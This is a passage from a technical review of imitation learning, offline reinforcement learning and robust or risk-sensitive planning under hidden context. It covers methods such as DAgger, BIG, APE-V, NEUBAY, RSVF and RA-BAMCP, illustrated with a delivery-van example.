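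Negative feedback should lower the belief from 0.20 to 0.10, but the off-policy learner raises it to 0.79. Because the learner then copies what the expert would do under that belief, it pulls the same arm again with probability 0.72, compared with 0.11 for the on-policy learner. A second negative result on the same arm raises the mistaken belief to 0.98. Swamy and colleagues call this repetition "latching". Engineers had already seen it in driving systems that kept repeating their last steering or braking command.

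The arithmetic also shows why the failure can appear suddenly. Each pull multiplies the odds of the pulled arm against any other by 0.9/0.025 = 36, while negative feedback multiplies them by 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Repeated pulls of a wrong arm lower its odds against the correct one on average only if the feedback is flipped less than about 2.3% of the time. If the expert is right only half the time, the action is weaker evidence and the threshold rises to about 13%.

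Swamy and colleagues found such sharp transitions in simulation. After 2,000 steps, the off-policy learner matched the expert for some combinations of error rates. For slightly different combinations, it stayed on the arm it had first picked at random and succeeded in one episode out of five. The on-policy learner matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. More demonstrations would not fix the off-policy learner, because its inference is already correct for the histories it trained on.

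### Training on the learner's own histories

The direct remedy is on-policy training, as in DAgger. The past actions in the training histories are then the learner's own, so the learner has no reason to treat them as information from the expert. Methods that run the learner in a simulator and match statistics of the expert's behaviour have the same advantage.

Swamy and colleagues support this with bounds on the long-run average gap between the expert's reward and the learner's. For a method like DAgger, the gap is at most Hε, where ε is the imitation error that remains late in a long episode and H is the most reward the expert can lose in recovering from one mistake. Early errors do not affect this bound. The bound for behavioural cloning adds up the errors from every step, including the unavoidable ones made before the learner could know the context, and Swamy and colleagues prove it is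 tight in some problems.

The stronger guarantee requires that the history eventually reveals the context and that mistakes are recoverable. The second condition can fail on a hill road with a steep drop, where one wrong guess about ice could send the car over the edge and good average behaviour later could not make up for it.

They also tested two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known to the expert but hidden from the learner. On HalfCheetah, the learner could observe only whether it was running too slowly or too fast. On Ant, it learned the target at step 200. Giving behavioural cloning the last five steps of history lowered its return on both robots. With the same history, DAgger showed no sharp decline and eventually predicted the expert's actions more accurately. Each comparison used only four runs, but the direction of the results agrees with the theory.

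### The imitation gap

Even with on-policy training, the learner has no example to copy when it should gather information. An expert who can tell that the road is icy doesn't need to test the brakes, and so never demonstrates a brake test, no matter how often the learner asks. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two doors. One hides gold, which gives a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, which gives a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and, in the simplest version, always reveals which door hides the tiger.

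The expert knows where the tiger is and opens the right door immediately. Across many demonstrations, each door is right half the time, so a naive imitator opens one at random and earns (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. An agent that listens first earns 10 − 1 = 9, ignoring discounting. This difference, known as the imitation gap, arises because the expert can observe something that the imitator can't.

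Vuorio and colleagues propose learning what the expert wants and then planning for an agent that knows less. Their method, BIG, has three stages.

1. Infer a posterior over reward functions from the demonstrations. The likelihood assumes that an expert in context c takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a, c)/α), where Q is the return the expert can expect and a small α means that the expert rarely errs. A Laplace approximation supplies the posterior.
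2. Set the reward for exploratory actions, such as listening, by a separate prior. This reward is k times the largest possible reward. In the example with the doors, the true cost of listening corresponds to k = −0.1.
3. Train a policy in a simulator to maximise the expected reward given its belief about the context, which it updates during the episode.

The second stage is necessary because the demonstrations do not show how large the penalty for listening is. Many reward functions explain the expert's behaviour equally well, and some penalise every action the expert never took.

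The prior on k strongly affects the result. When listening was unreliable, agents with a higher average k listened longer and found the gold more often, while agents with a low k listened too little. At k = 1, listening gave as much reward as finding the gold, so the agent never opened a door. In a larger maze that the agent saw as an image, a middle range of values led to about the same behaviour as a hand-written reward. Inverse reinforcement learning without the prior produced an agent that first chose a door at random.

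Inferring the context also matters for learning the reward. Vuorio and colleagues built an example in which the expert's preferred route was available in only 10% of episodes, so most demonstrations used a lower-reward route. A method that ignored the context wrongly inferred that the expert preferred the lower-reward route, and it learned a worse policy. A method that inferred the context learned a policy that matched one trained on the true reward.

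These experiments gave the agent several things that a real deployment would have to supply. The agent used the exact posterior over contexts instead of a learned encoder, the designers listed the exploratory actions in advance, and the simulator drew contexts from the same prior as the test. For the van, someone would need to know that testing the brakes is safe, set a penalty for it, and include ice in the simulator.

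## Learning from a fixed dataset: penalising uncertainty or adapting to it

Most of the agents that learned to infer hidden conditions could practise in a simulator or in many training environments, but an offline reinforcement learning agent cannot. It receives a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards, such as a delivery van's logs from three winters, and must learn a policy without trying any actions itself. Unlike behavioural cloning, offline reinforcement learning uses the recorded rewards, so the agent can combine the best parts of many mediocre trips and outperform the drivers who made them.

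### Why actions missing from the data look too good

In Q-learning, the training target for a recorded step is

r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over every action available in the next state, including those no driver took there. The network has to extrapolate the values of those actions. Some of its estimates are too high and others too low, and the maximum selects the ones that are too high. Suppose ten actions are all worth 5, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is then 6.5 on average. This overestimate enters the target for the previous state, and the error grows as training passes it backwards. If this happened at every step with γ = 0.99, the values would end up about 150 too high.

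An agent that can act in the environment corrects an overestimated value by trying the action and receiving a low reward. An offline agent cannot do this, so its policy tends to favour the actions with the least evidence. The policy then leaves the states and actions that the data cover, as a cloned policy does when it drifts off course, even if the environment never changes.

### Two ways to treat what the data leave open

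A common starting point for both approaches is an ensemble of models, fitted to the data, that predict the reward and next state. A conservative method trains the policy on predicted rewards r̂ minus a multiple λ of the ensemble disagreement U:

r̂(s, a) − λ U(s, a)

A stricter version seeks the policy that does best in the worst model m among a set 𝔐 of models consistent with the data:

max_π min_{m ∈ 𝔐} J(π, m)

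Ni and colleagues show that the penalty approximates a softened version of this worst-case problem. They also show that methods that ignore all actions missing from the data behave as if each one led to an inescapable state with the lowest possible reward. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this gives every missing action a value of −100.

The Bayesian alternative is the objective of the epistemic POMDP, with a posterior that comes from the dataset D:

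max_π E_{m ~ P(m | D)} [ J(π, m) ]

The objective neither penalises nor rewards uncertainty in itself. Because the policy can have memory, it can also try an uncertain action to learn from the result, as in the van's brake test.

### The arm that nobody pulled

Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-armed bandit, where each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Their dataset contains 1,000 pulls of arm 0, which gives a reward half the time, and none of arm 1. The ensemble's predictions varied about ten times as much for arm 1 as for arm 0, with some of those for arm 1 above 0.5 and some below. At test time each agent had 100 pulls, and the true probability for arm 1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.99.

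With a large enough penalty, the conservative agent always pulled arm 0. The Bayesian agent briefly tried arm 1 before committing to one of the two arms. It earned slightly less than the conservative agent when arm 1 was worse and clearly more when arm 1 was better.

A simple rule shows roughly how much is at stake. Pull arm 1 ten times, keep it if at least six pulls pay, and otherwise return to arm 0. Its expected totals over 100 pulls follow from the binomial distribution:

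| Probability that arm 1 pays | Always arm 0 | Ten trials, then commit | Always the better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 45.1 | 50 |
| 0.30 | 50 | 47.1 | 50 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 52.8 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 50 | 67.3 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99.0 | 99 |

The rule loses at most 5 on average, and it can gain up to 50. A Bayes-optimal agent would do better on average, for instance by giving up after a run of early failures.

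Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on the prior and on how many pulls remain. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward with probability either 0.7 or 0.3. Ten trials gain 17.3 if the probability is 0.7 and lose 2.9 if it is 0.3, so they increase the expected reward if the 0.7 case has a probability above 14%. In a game of only 20 pulls, this threshold rises to 36%. With a single pull, the agent should choose the arm with the higher mean.

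The dataset contains no information about arm 1, so the ensemble's predictions for it depend on the networks' random starting weights and how the networks generalise. The Bayesian agent explored because some of those predictions happened to be above 0.5. If every network had predicted 0.4, the agent would have had no reason to try the arm. Exploring is also less risky in this game, where a bad pull loses at most half a point on average, than on a hill road, where an untried manoeuvre could end the trip.

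Ni and colleagues also prove that the Bayes-optimal policy beats the worst-case policy by a definite margin on some datasets. The proof uses the ratio of a model's error on the states and actions that a policy visits to its error on the dataset. Suppose one model has posterior probability 0.9, with a squared error of 0.02 along the policy's path and 0.01 on the data. A second model has probability 0.1 and fits the data perfectly, but has a squared error of 0.5 along the path. The worst-case ratio is infinite because the second model's error on the data is zero. The Bayesian ratio averages the errors before dividing, which gives (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 7.6. The theorem does not show how often real datasets are like this.

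### APE-V: a policy conditioned on its belief

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, had already argued for adaptation, using the example of a city where most recorded trips follow the main roads and a few take a shorter side street. An ordinary algorithm takes the side street and may get stuck there, while a pessimistic one always takes the main road. An adaptive policy starts down the side street and turns back if it meets heavy traffic. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in some problems even the best memoryless policy does far worse than the best adaptive one.

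Their algorithm, APE-V, avoids modelling the environment. It trains an ensemble of value functions Q₁, …, Qₙ, each standing in for one possible environment, and gives the policy π(a | s, b) a vector b of weights over them. The weights start equal. After each step, APE-V updates them by

b′ₖ ∝ bₖ exp( −[ Qₖ(s, b, a) − (r + γ E Qₖ(s′, b, a′)) ]² )

The bracketed term is the gap between the value predicted for the action and the sum of the reward received and the value predicted for what follows. If two value functions start with equal weights and have gaps of 0.5 and 2, their weights become 0.98 and 0.02. The squared gap replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so the weights only roughly imitate a posterior. For instance, rescaling the rewards would change how quickly the weights move.

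The policy learns to maximise the weighted average Σ bₖ Qₖ(s, b, a) for many randomly chosen values of b, which prepares it for whatever weights it reaches during an episode. The value functions also account for the next update of b, so an action can gain value because its outcome will improve later choices.

Ghosh and colleagues tested APE-V in a room with four doors, where a photograph indicates which door is unlocked. The adaptive policy often escaped even when only one ensemble member gave correct predictions for the photograph. A conservative policy did badly in these cases because the other members' wrong predictions led it to penalise the correct door.

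They also built an offline version of the Procgen maze game, with data from every location in the training mazes. With 200 training mazes, APE-V solved 31% of new mazes, compared with 23% for a conservative ensemble and 24% for a method without an ensemble. With 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% and the others solved 75%, but this difference was no larger than the reported uncertainty over four runs.

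On D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots, APE-V's gains were small. It scored 90.3 on one walking dataset, compared with 87.9 for SAC-N, the conservative method it was built on, but on a hopping dataset it scored 98.5 to SAC-N's 101.8. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that these datasets rarely leave several distinct hypotheses for a policy to choose among.

APE-V was also partly conservative, because it builds on SAC-N, which trains each value function on the lowest prediction in an ensemble. Other Bayesian-inspired methods combined adaptation with conservatism too. MAPLE (2021) trained a policy with memory in an ensemble of world models, but it kept an uncertainty penalty and limited simulated rollouts to 20 steps.

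### Why NEUBAY imagines long episodes

Removing the penalty brings back the overvaluation that the penalty was there to suppress. NEUBAY, the algorithm that Ni and colleagues propose, counters it by training on long imagined trajectories, or rollouts. If a rollout lasts H steps, the training target for its first action is

Σ_{j=0}^{H−1} γʲ r̂_{t+j+1} + γᴴ Q(h_{t+H}, a_{t+H})

The sum consists of rewards predicted by a world model, and the last term is the value network's estimate of the return after the rollout ends. This estimate is the main source of overvaluation. When rollouts are short, many end in situations from which no training update starts, so no update directly corrects the values of those situations.

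Suppose the value estimate at the end of a rollout is 100 too high and γ = 0.99. The error adds 95 to the target after a 5-step rollout, 37 after 100 steps and 5 after 300. Long rollouts therefore rely less on the value network but more on the world model, whose errors accumulate with each imagined step. They help only if the model stays accurate for long enough.

NEUBAY works as follows:

1. Train 128 world models on the dataset and keep the 100 with the lowest error on held-out data.
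2. Record the highest ensemble disagreement found anywhere in the dataset.
3. Draw a real history from the dataset, ending at a random time step, and draw one of the 100 models.
4. Let the policy continue from that history inside the chosen model. Stop when the disagreement exceeds the recorded maximum, or when the episode ends.
5. Train a policy and a value function, both with recurrent memory, on a mixture of the real and imagined steps.
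6. Repeat steps 3 to 5. At test time, keep all weights fixed and let the policy adapt through its memory.

The model stays the same throughout a rollout, as in the epistemic POMDP. Many earlier methods drew a new model at every step, which would leave the agent little to infer from its memory.

Each world model also normalises its internal features, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so drift grows at most linearly with the number of steps. On one HalfCheetah dataset, predictions without this normalisation diverged after about ten steps.

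Stopping when disagreement is high works only if disagreement rises when the predictions go wrong. In Dreamer's compressed world model, it did not reliably rise. NEUBAY predicts physical quantities directly, as did the model whose disagreement stayed high in the comparison by Berger and colleagues.

The cutoff also makes NEUBAY less exploratory than the agent in the bandit experiment, which ran every imagined episode to the end. In that experiment, the models disagreed far more about arm 1 than about anything in the dataset. NEUBAY's rule would have stopped each rollout at the first pull of arm 1, so the agent would never have practised what to do after seeing the result. On the robot tasks, too, the agent can practise adapting only where the models disagree no more than their maximum disagreement on the dataset.

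### How NEUBAY compares with conservative methods

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. The scores below are averages, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100. In the locomotion tasks, robots run, hop or walk. NeoRL's locomotion datasets come from more deterministic policies than D4RL's, so they cover fewer situations. In Adroit, a robot manipulates objects such as a pen or a hammer. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal in a maze.

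| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY thus trails the best conservative method on average in all four groups, though only narrowly in the first. It achieved the highest mean score to date on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those improvements were statistically significant. The largest improvement was on a pen-handling dataset, where the best score rose from 74.1 to 91.3.

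The results across datasets fit the bandit example fairly well. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets that came from poor behaviour, and on 5 of the 7 that combined mediocre behaviour with moderately broad coverage. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage. On one narrow dataset for the hopping robot, it scored 54.2, while the best conservative method scored 110.8.

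A policy can adapt only among the hypotheses in its ensemble, and a narrow dataset gives the networks little basis for plausible hypotheses about what lies beyond it. This limits how much adaptation can help, even though a narrow dataset leaves so much unknown. Ni and colleagues likewise suspect that the approximation of the posterior is the problem.

The scores also depend on information that a real offline designer would lack. For each dataset, Ni and colleagues chose the memory network's learning rate and the weight of real data in training by testing the resulting policies in the true environment. This is common practice and the baselines benefited from it too, so the comparison is reasonable. For the van, however, it would mean testing many candidate policies on the icy road to find out which was safe.

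### Which parts matter

Ni and colleagues then changed one part of NEUBAY at a time. The Adroit and AntMaze averages in this table leave out tasks with scores of about zero, so they are higher than those above.

| Version | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUBAY | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 5 world models instead of 100 | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| Rollouts stopped at the 90th percentile of disagreement | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
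| Moderate uncertainty penalty (λ = 0.2) | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| Heavy uncertainty penalty (λ = 5) | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| No memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

Rollout length had the largest effect outside AntMaze. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of NEUBAY's rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the dataset. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts at the 90th percentile of disagreement, the score fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets, and the estimated values rose far above the policies' actual returns. This is strong evidence that long rollouts control overvaluation.

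It is weaker evidence for the Bayesian principle, because conservative methods can use long rollouts too. Ni and colleagues point out that MOReL, an early conservative method, used rollouts of up to 500 steps, and that the recent ADM-v2 combines full-length rollouts with an uncertainty penalty.

Removing the agent's memory tests adaptation more directly. Without memory, the agent scored only about four points lower on D4RL locomotion and about two points higher on NeoRL, which suggests that adapting during the episode contributed little to the locomotion scores. But in AntMaze, the score fell from 43.2 to 1.3. The exact goal position there varies and is hidden from the robot, so memory may have helped it search for the goal as well as resolve uncertainty left by gaps in the data.

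Small penalties made little difference on average to D4RL locomotion, but the effect on some datasets was large. The right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on the narrow hopping dataset and from 24.5 to 48.2 on another. Each dataset that benefited needed a different penalty. Heavy penalties significantly worsened performance on six of eight low-quality datasets, as expected from the bandit example.

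NEUBAY is still slightly conservative. When it computes training targets, it samples two of its ten value networks and uses the lower prediction, a standard way to avoid overestimating values in ordinary reinforcement learning. Ni and colleagues report that replacing this part of the algorithm had only a secondary effect.

### Gaps in the data and changed conditions

None of these results shows that APE-V or NEUBAY can handle a changed environment. The robot benchmarks test each policy in the same simulator that produced its data. They measure how well a method copes with gaps in the dataset, including states that the learned policy reaches but the original one did not, rather than with changes in friction, motor strength or the reward after data collection. The locked-door and maze experiments come closer to testing a changed environment because they use new photographs and mazes, but these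 come from the same source as the training examples.

There is also reason to doubt that they would, because both methods assume that the test environment is the one that generated the data. Suppose the van's logs contain thousands of stops on one stretch of road, all of about 20 metres, and a new surface lengthens them to 30. All 100 world models will predict about 20 metres, so neither reweighting them nor penalising their disagreement can help. A Bayesian designer could add hypotheses in which the road changes after the logs end, but neither algorithm does this.

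In their September 2026 position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues explicitly separate the two problems. They observe that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves through interaction after offline training. They propose scoring a policy by its total return over several episodes in each test environment, with its memory carried over between episodes. Some environments would match the data and others would have changed.

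### Should offline training leave room to adapt?

They argue more broadly that when a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should produce an "adaptive policy prior" instead of a finished policy. Such a policy has memory, still tries uncertain but promising actions, and corrects itself when they fail. After deployment, it could learn through memory alone, through planning, or through temporary or permanent changes to its weights.

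The main argument is that conservatism can prevent a policy from later discovering useful actions. If offline training gives a useful action a probability of one in a million, the policy will hardly ever try it, so later training will rarely discover its value. Ni and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning on large pretrained models often mostly reweights behaviours the models already have, which would make it hard to recover actions that earlier training had nearly ruled out.

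One reply is that offline training only needs to supply a good starting point and can leave adaptation to later online training. The position paper accepts this where interaction is plentiful. But where each trial is slow or expensive, a narrow starting point limits what online training can find.

One argument for conservatism is that value estimates for unrecorded actions are unreliable. NEUBAY's long rollouts partly address this problem, at least where the world models are good. The safety argument is harder to answer. The position paper accepts that moderate conservatism may still be necessary, and the NEUBAY paper recommends restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

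An agent that maximises its average return can still avoid rare disasters. If an untried side road gains 10 with probability 0.99 and loses 2,000 in a crash with probability 0.01, its mean return is −10.1, so a Bayesian agent avoids it. But this only works if some of the agent's models predict the crash. If the logs contain no crashes, perhaps none of the models will predict one, and the side road will appear to be worth about 10. An uncertainty penalty could still keep the van on the main road, because it only requires the models' predictions to differ about something, such as the grip on the first bend.

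## Weighing bad cases: worst-case and tail-risk objectives over a posterior

In offline learning, a designer can keep the van off an untried side road by penalizing uncertainty or by planning for the worst model that fits the logs. Planning for the worst model requires choosing which models to include. The plan ignores real dangers if the designer includes too few, but if there are too many, the safest plan may be to leave the van in the depot.

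### The robust MDP

Researchers call this worst-case problem a robust MDP, and the set of plausible transition functions its ambiguity set. Most methods use rectangular sets, in which an imaginary adversary picks the worst transition probabilities separately for each state and action. The optimal values then satisfy a robust Bellman equation, which Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give in this form:

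V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

A common choice for 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions p with ‖p − p̄‖₁ ≤ ψ, where p̄ is the best estimate, ψ is the radius of the set and ‖p − p̄‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Moving a probability of 0.05 from one outcome of p̄ to another gives a distribution at a distance of 0.1 from p̄.

Suppose the van is either on the road or stuck in a ditch, where it stays and earns nothing. Driving slowly earns 1 per step and never ends in the ditch. Driving fast earns 2 per step and keeps the van on the road with probability q, estimated at 0.95. With γ = 0.9, slow driving is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and fast driving is worth 2/(1 − 0.9q).

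| Radius ψ | Lowest q in the set | Fast | Slow | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 13.8 | 10 | Fast |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 10.5 | 10 | Fast |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 10 | Slow |

The choice changes at a radius of about 0.12, so the size of the set matters as much as the estimate at its centre.

Rectangular sets make the computation easy, but they can include impossible worst cases. A wind that slows the van on the way out should help it on the way back, yet a rectangular set lets the adversary create a headwind in both directions. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give this as one reason why robust policies are often too cautious. Another is that designers struggle to construct tight sets and make them too large.

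### Fitting the set to the decision

A posterior can supply a smaller set. Suppose that of ten fast descents in the logs, three ended in a skid to the left, two in a skid to the right and five in a clean stop. (Petrik and Russell use the same counts in an abstract example.) The designer wants a 90% confidence lower bound on the probability of a clean stop.

The standard method uses a Hoeffding bound, which needs no prior. Its radius is √((2/n) ln(SA·2^S/δ)) for n observations, S states, A actions and a permitted failure probability δ. With S = 3, A = 1 and δ = 0.1, the radius is 1.05, which is enough to shift 0.52 of the probability mass, so the lower bound is zero.

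The Bayesian version starts from a uniform Dirichlet prior and takes the smallest set around the posterior mean that has the required posterior probability. Its radius is about 0.62, and the lower bound rises to 0.15. But this set also guards against mistakes about the ratio of left skids to right skids, which doesn't matter if both are equally bad. If the designer looks only at the posterior for a clean stop, the bound is 0.22. (Both Bayesian figures share out the permitted 10% over three states, as Petrik and Russell do.)

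In a longer problem, the designer does not know in advance which mistakes matter, because the value of each next state depends on the policy and the policy depends on the set. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, works around this circularity. It builds a set that is safe for one guess at the values, solves the robust MDP, adds the resulting values to its list of guesses and enlarges the set until it is safe for every guess on the list. It stops when the set is already safe for the new values. If this never happens, the designer can use the ordinary credible region for the remaining states.

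In a one-step test at 95% confidence, the Hoeffding and credible-region estimates never exceeded the true return. RSVF's estimates exceeded it 5% of the time, as intended, and were closer to the true optimum on average. In two multi-step problems, RSVF again gave the tightest estimates of the robust methods, but they never exceeded the true return, so it was more cautious than necessary. The guarantee is an average over the posterior, so its reliability depends on the quality of the prior.

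### A robust policy that never reaches the goal

Derman and colleagues show that an oversized uncertainty set can stop an agent from completing its task. In their gridworld, a rover crosses a 10-by-10 grid, and each step towards the goal ends the episode in failure with probability p. They trained the agents at p = 0.005. A robust version of DQN, which planned for the worst of 15 values of p sampled between 0 and 1, never reached the goal, even at p = 0.005, because it avoided moving towards it. If the samples were uniform, the largest of the 15 would be 0.94 on average, and avoiding the goal is correct when failure is that likely.

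Their remedy, URBE, keeps the worst-case values but adds exploration where the posterior is uncertain. The agent picks the action with the highest

Q̂(s, a) + ζ √w(s, a)

where Q̂ is the worst-case value, ζ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution and w is an upper bound on the posterior variance of Q̂. A Bellman equation passes w back from later states to earlier ones, and the local part of w shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n visits.

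The neural-network version, DQN-URBE, reached the goal at both p = 0.005 and p = 0.2. An agent that explored in a similar way without worst-case values did well at p = 0.005, but above p = 0.2 it earned less than the rover that stayed away. In a pole-balancing task, Derman and colleagues lengthened the pole from 0.75 to 1.25 during training. DQN-URBE returned to the maximum reward, but the robust DQN did not.

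These results are better evidence for exploration than for Bayesian ambiguity sets. DQN-URBE kept its set of 15 models fixed, and Derman and colleagues acknowledge that the neural version violates several assumptions behind w. The robust DQN visited a narrow range of states in the pole task, so it may have had too little experience to learn a better policy.

Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, considers worst-case planning natural for a policy that will run many times, since good and bad luck then average out and only uncertainty about the model remains. But worst-case planning doesn't account for how likely each case is, so a designer with a posterior may prefer conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average performance over the worst fraction α of cases.

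### An adversary with a budget

Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. They prove that the adversary who reweights the outcomes can then change both the prior over environments and the transition probabilities within each environment. Let δ(T) be the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of environment T, and let ξ₁, …, ξ_H be the factors for the successive transitions in an episode. The adversary's budget is

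δ(T) · ξ₁ · ξ₂ ⋯ ξ_H ≤ 1/α

This budget explains the CVaR of 0.8 at α = 0.5 for fast driving on the frosty road, which earned −4 on ice and either 12 or 8 on a dry road. No product of factors can exceed 2. The adversary uses the whole budget for ice by doubling its probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The probability of a dry road then falls from 0.7 to 0.4, a factor of 0.57. The adversary can also double the probability of earning 8 on a dry road, from 0.5 to 1, because the product is only 1.14. The mean becomes 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × 8 = 0.8.

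To plan over several steps, Rigter and colleagues add a variable y to the state. It starts at α, and after each step they multiply it by the factor the adversary applied to the outcome that occurred. If the van discovers ice, y rises from 0.5 to 1 and the adversary has no budget left, so the van maximises its mean return from then on.

Their algorithm, RA-BAMCP, is a tree search in which the agent's actions alternate with the adversary's changes and random outcomes. They tested it on a betting game with six rounds, a starting stake of 10 and an unknown probability of winning. The prior mean of that probability is 0.91, but the prior also allows values near zero. The probability of six straight losses is one in 1.8 million if calculated from the mean alone, but 1.9% under the full prior. When both planners were optimised for the worst 3% of games, the one that used only the mean averaged 0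 in those games and RA-BAMCP averaged 9.98. RA-BAMCP also averaged 10.00 over all games, so it protected its stake by hardly betting. A planner that maximised average return averaged 59.4 over all games.

The other test was a car-navigation problem with unknown travel times on four types of road:

| Planner | Mean return | Worst 20% | Worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search for the mean | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
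| RA-BAMCP for the worst 20% | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| RA-BAMCP for the worst 3% | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |
| Policy gradient for the worst 20% | 49.7 | 24.7 | 10.1 |

RA-BAMCP gained 6.3 points in the worst fifth of trips and gave up 11.8 points of mean return. Rigter and colleagues count the policy-gradient result as poor, because the method seems to have stopped at a local optimum. A designer might well prefer it, since it achieved about half of RA-BAMCP's gain while losing only 0.5 points of mean return. Most of the loss in mean return came from pursuing the last few points of CVaR. The experimenters drew the true environments from the planner's own prior, so these figures don't measure protection against a wrong prior.

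Some designers may want different levels of caution about luck and about the model. Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use an inner risk measure for luck and an outer one for uncertainty about the transitions. In their example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the income distribution. The policymaker can look at that average in the worse half of the plausible distributions, which keeps uncertainty about the distribution separate from inequality within it. In the van example, caution at the 0.5 level gives fast driving a score of 4.4 if it applies only to luck and 1.6 if it applies only to uncertainty about the road surface.

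Han and colleagues reapply both measures at every step, which yields a Bellman equation but compounds the caution. An adversary who can double probabilities at each of ten steps can make a history up to 1,024 times as likely. Rigter and colleagues give the adversary a single budget for the whole history, so at α = 0.5 it can make a history at most twice as likely.

### Caution that fades as data accumulate

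A fixed ambiguity set stays the same size however much the agent learns. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, instead use a quantile of the posterior:

V(s) = max_a { r(s, a) + γ · quantile_α[ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ] }

Each draw of p from the posterior gives a different expected value for the next state. At α = 0.1, the agent plans with the 0.1 quantile of these values, which 90% of them exceed. An α below 0.5 makes the agent cautious, while an α above 0.5 makes it optimistic and encourages it to try actions it has little data on.

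Song and colleagues prove how the effect shrinks. For a fixed policy with true value V and quantile value V_α, after N observations,

√N (I − γP)(V_α − V) → Normal(γλ, diag(γ²σ²)), with λ(s) = z_α σ(s)

Here P is the policy's true transition matrix, z_α is the standard normal quantile (−1.28 for α = 0.1), and σ²(s) is the variance of the next state's value divided by the share of the data from s. So the average shift in each update is z_α times the standard deviation of the next state's value, divided by the square root of the number of visits. For fast driving in the two-state example, that standard deviation is 3.0, so at α = 0.1 the shift is −0.39 after 100 visits, −0.19 after 400 and −0.04 after 10,000.

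This behaviour is right for uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but unhelpful if the environment changes later. After 10,000 dry descents, the van would drive its first icy one with almost no caution, unless its model treated ice as a separate state. The theorem assumes that all the data come from the environment where the policy will act.

Using a quantile at each step also doesn't guarantee the same confidence level for the whole return. In a world of 16 states, Song and colleagues' result requires a quantile level of about 0.0066 at each step, rather than 0.1, for the true values to exceed the computed ones with 90% posterior probability.

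They propose an algorithm, AQ-BRMDP, that raises the level during learning:

α = max{ 1 − δ · r · ln(2k)/√k, α_min }

In this formula, k counts the learning phases, r compares an action's visits with the average, δ sets the sensitivity, and α_min is the minimum level. With δ = 1 and evenly spread visits, the level is 0.47 in phase 100 and 0.90 in phase 10,000. Rarely visited actions get a higher level, so the agent starts exploring them sooner.

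In RiverSwim, a chain of states with a tiny reward near the start and a large one at the far end, fixed caution greatly reduced reward. With six states, an agent at α = 0.1 stayed near the start and earned about 0.005 per step. With ten states, agents at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all got stuck there, while AQ-BRMDP reached the far end. Since the 0.5 agent is roughly risk-neutral, the problem in the longer chain was too little exploration as well as too much caution.

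Caution was more useful in a grid with a shortcut that led into a trap 70% or 90% of the time. Every fixed level lost less reward than Thompson sampling, which sometimes drew a model in which the shortcut looked safe. A level of 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 could do worse than 0.3.

### Uncertainty about the reward

An imitator may know exactly how the road behaves and still not know what the driver was trying to achieve. Perhaps the driver avoided a grass verge because it damages the tyres, or perhaps the verge just never lay on the way. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, infer a posterior over reward functions R from demonstrations and then solve

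max_π λ E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR[ψ(π, R)]

Their method, BROIL, maximises the mean at λ = 1 and only the tail at λ = 0. The score ψ can be the policy's expected return or its margin over the demonstrator's return. In a small MDP with known dynamics, the return under each sampled reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, so a linear program finds the best policy. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

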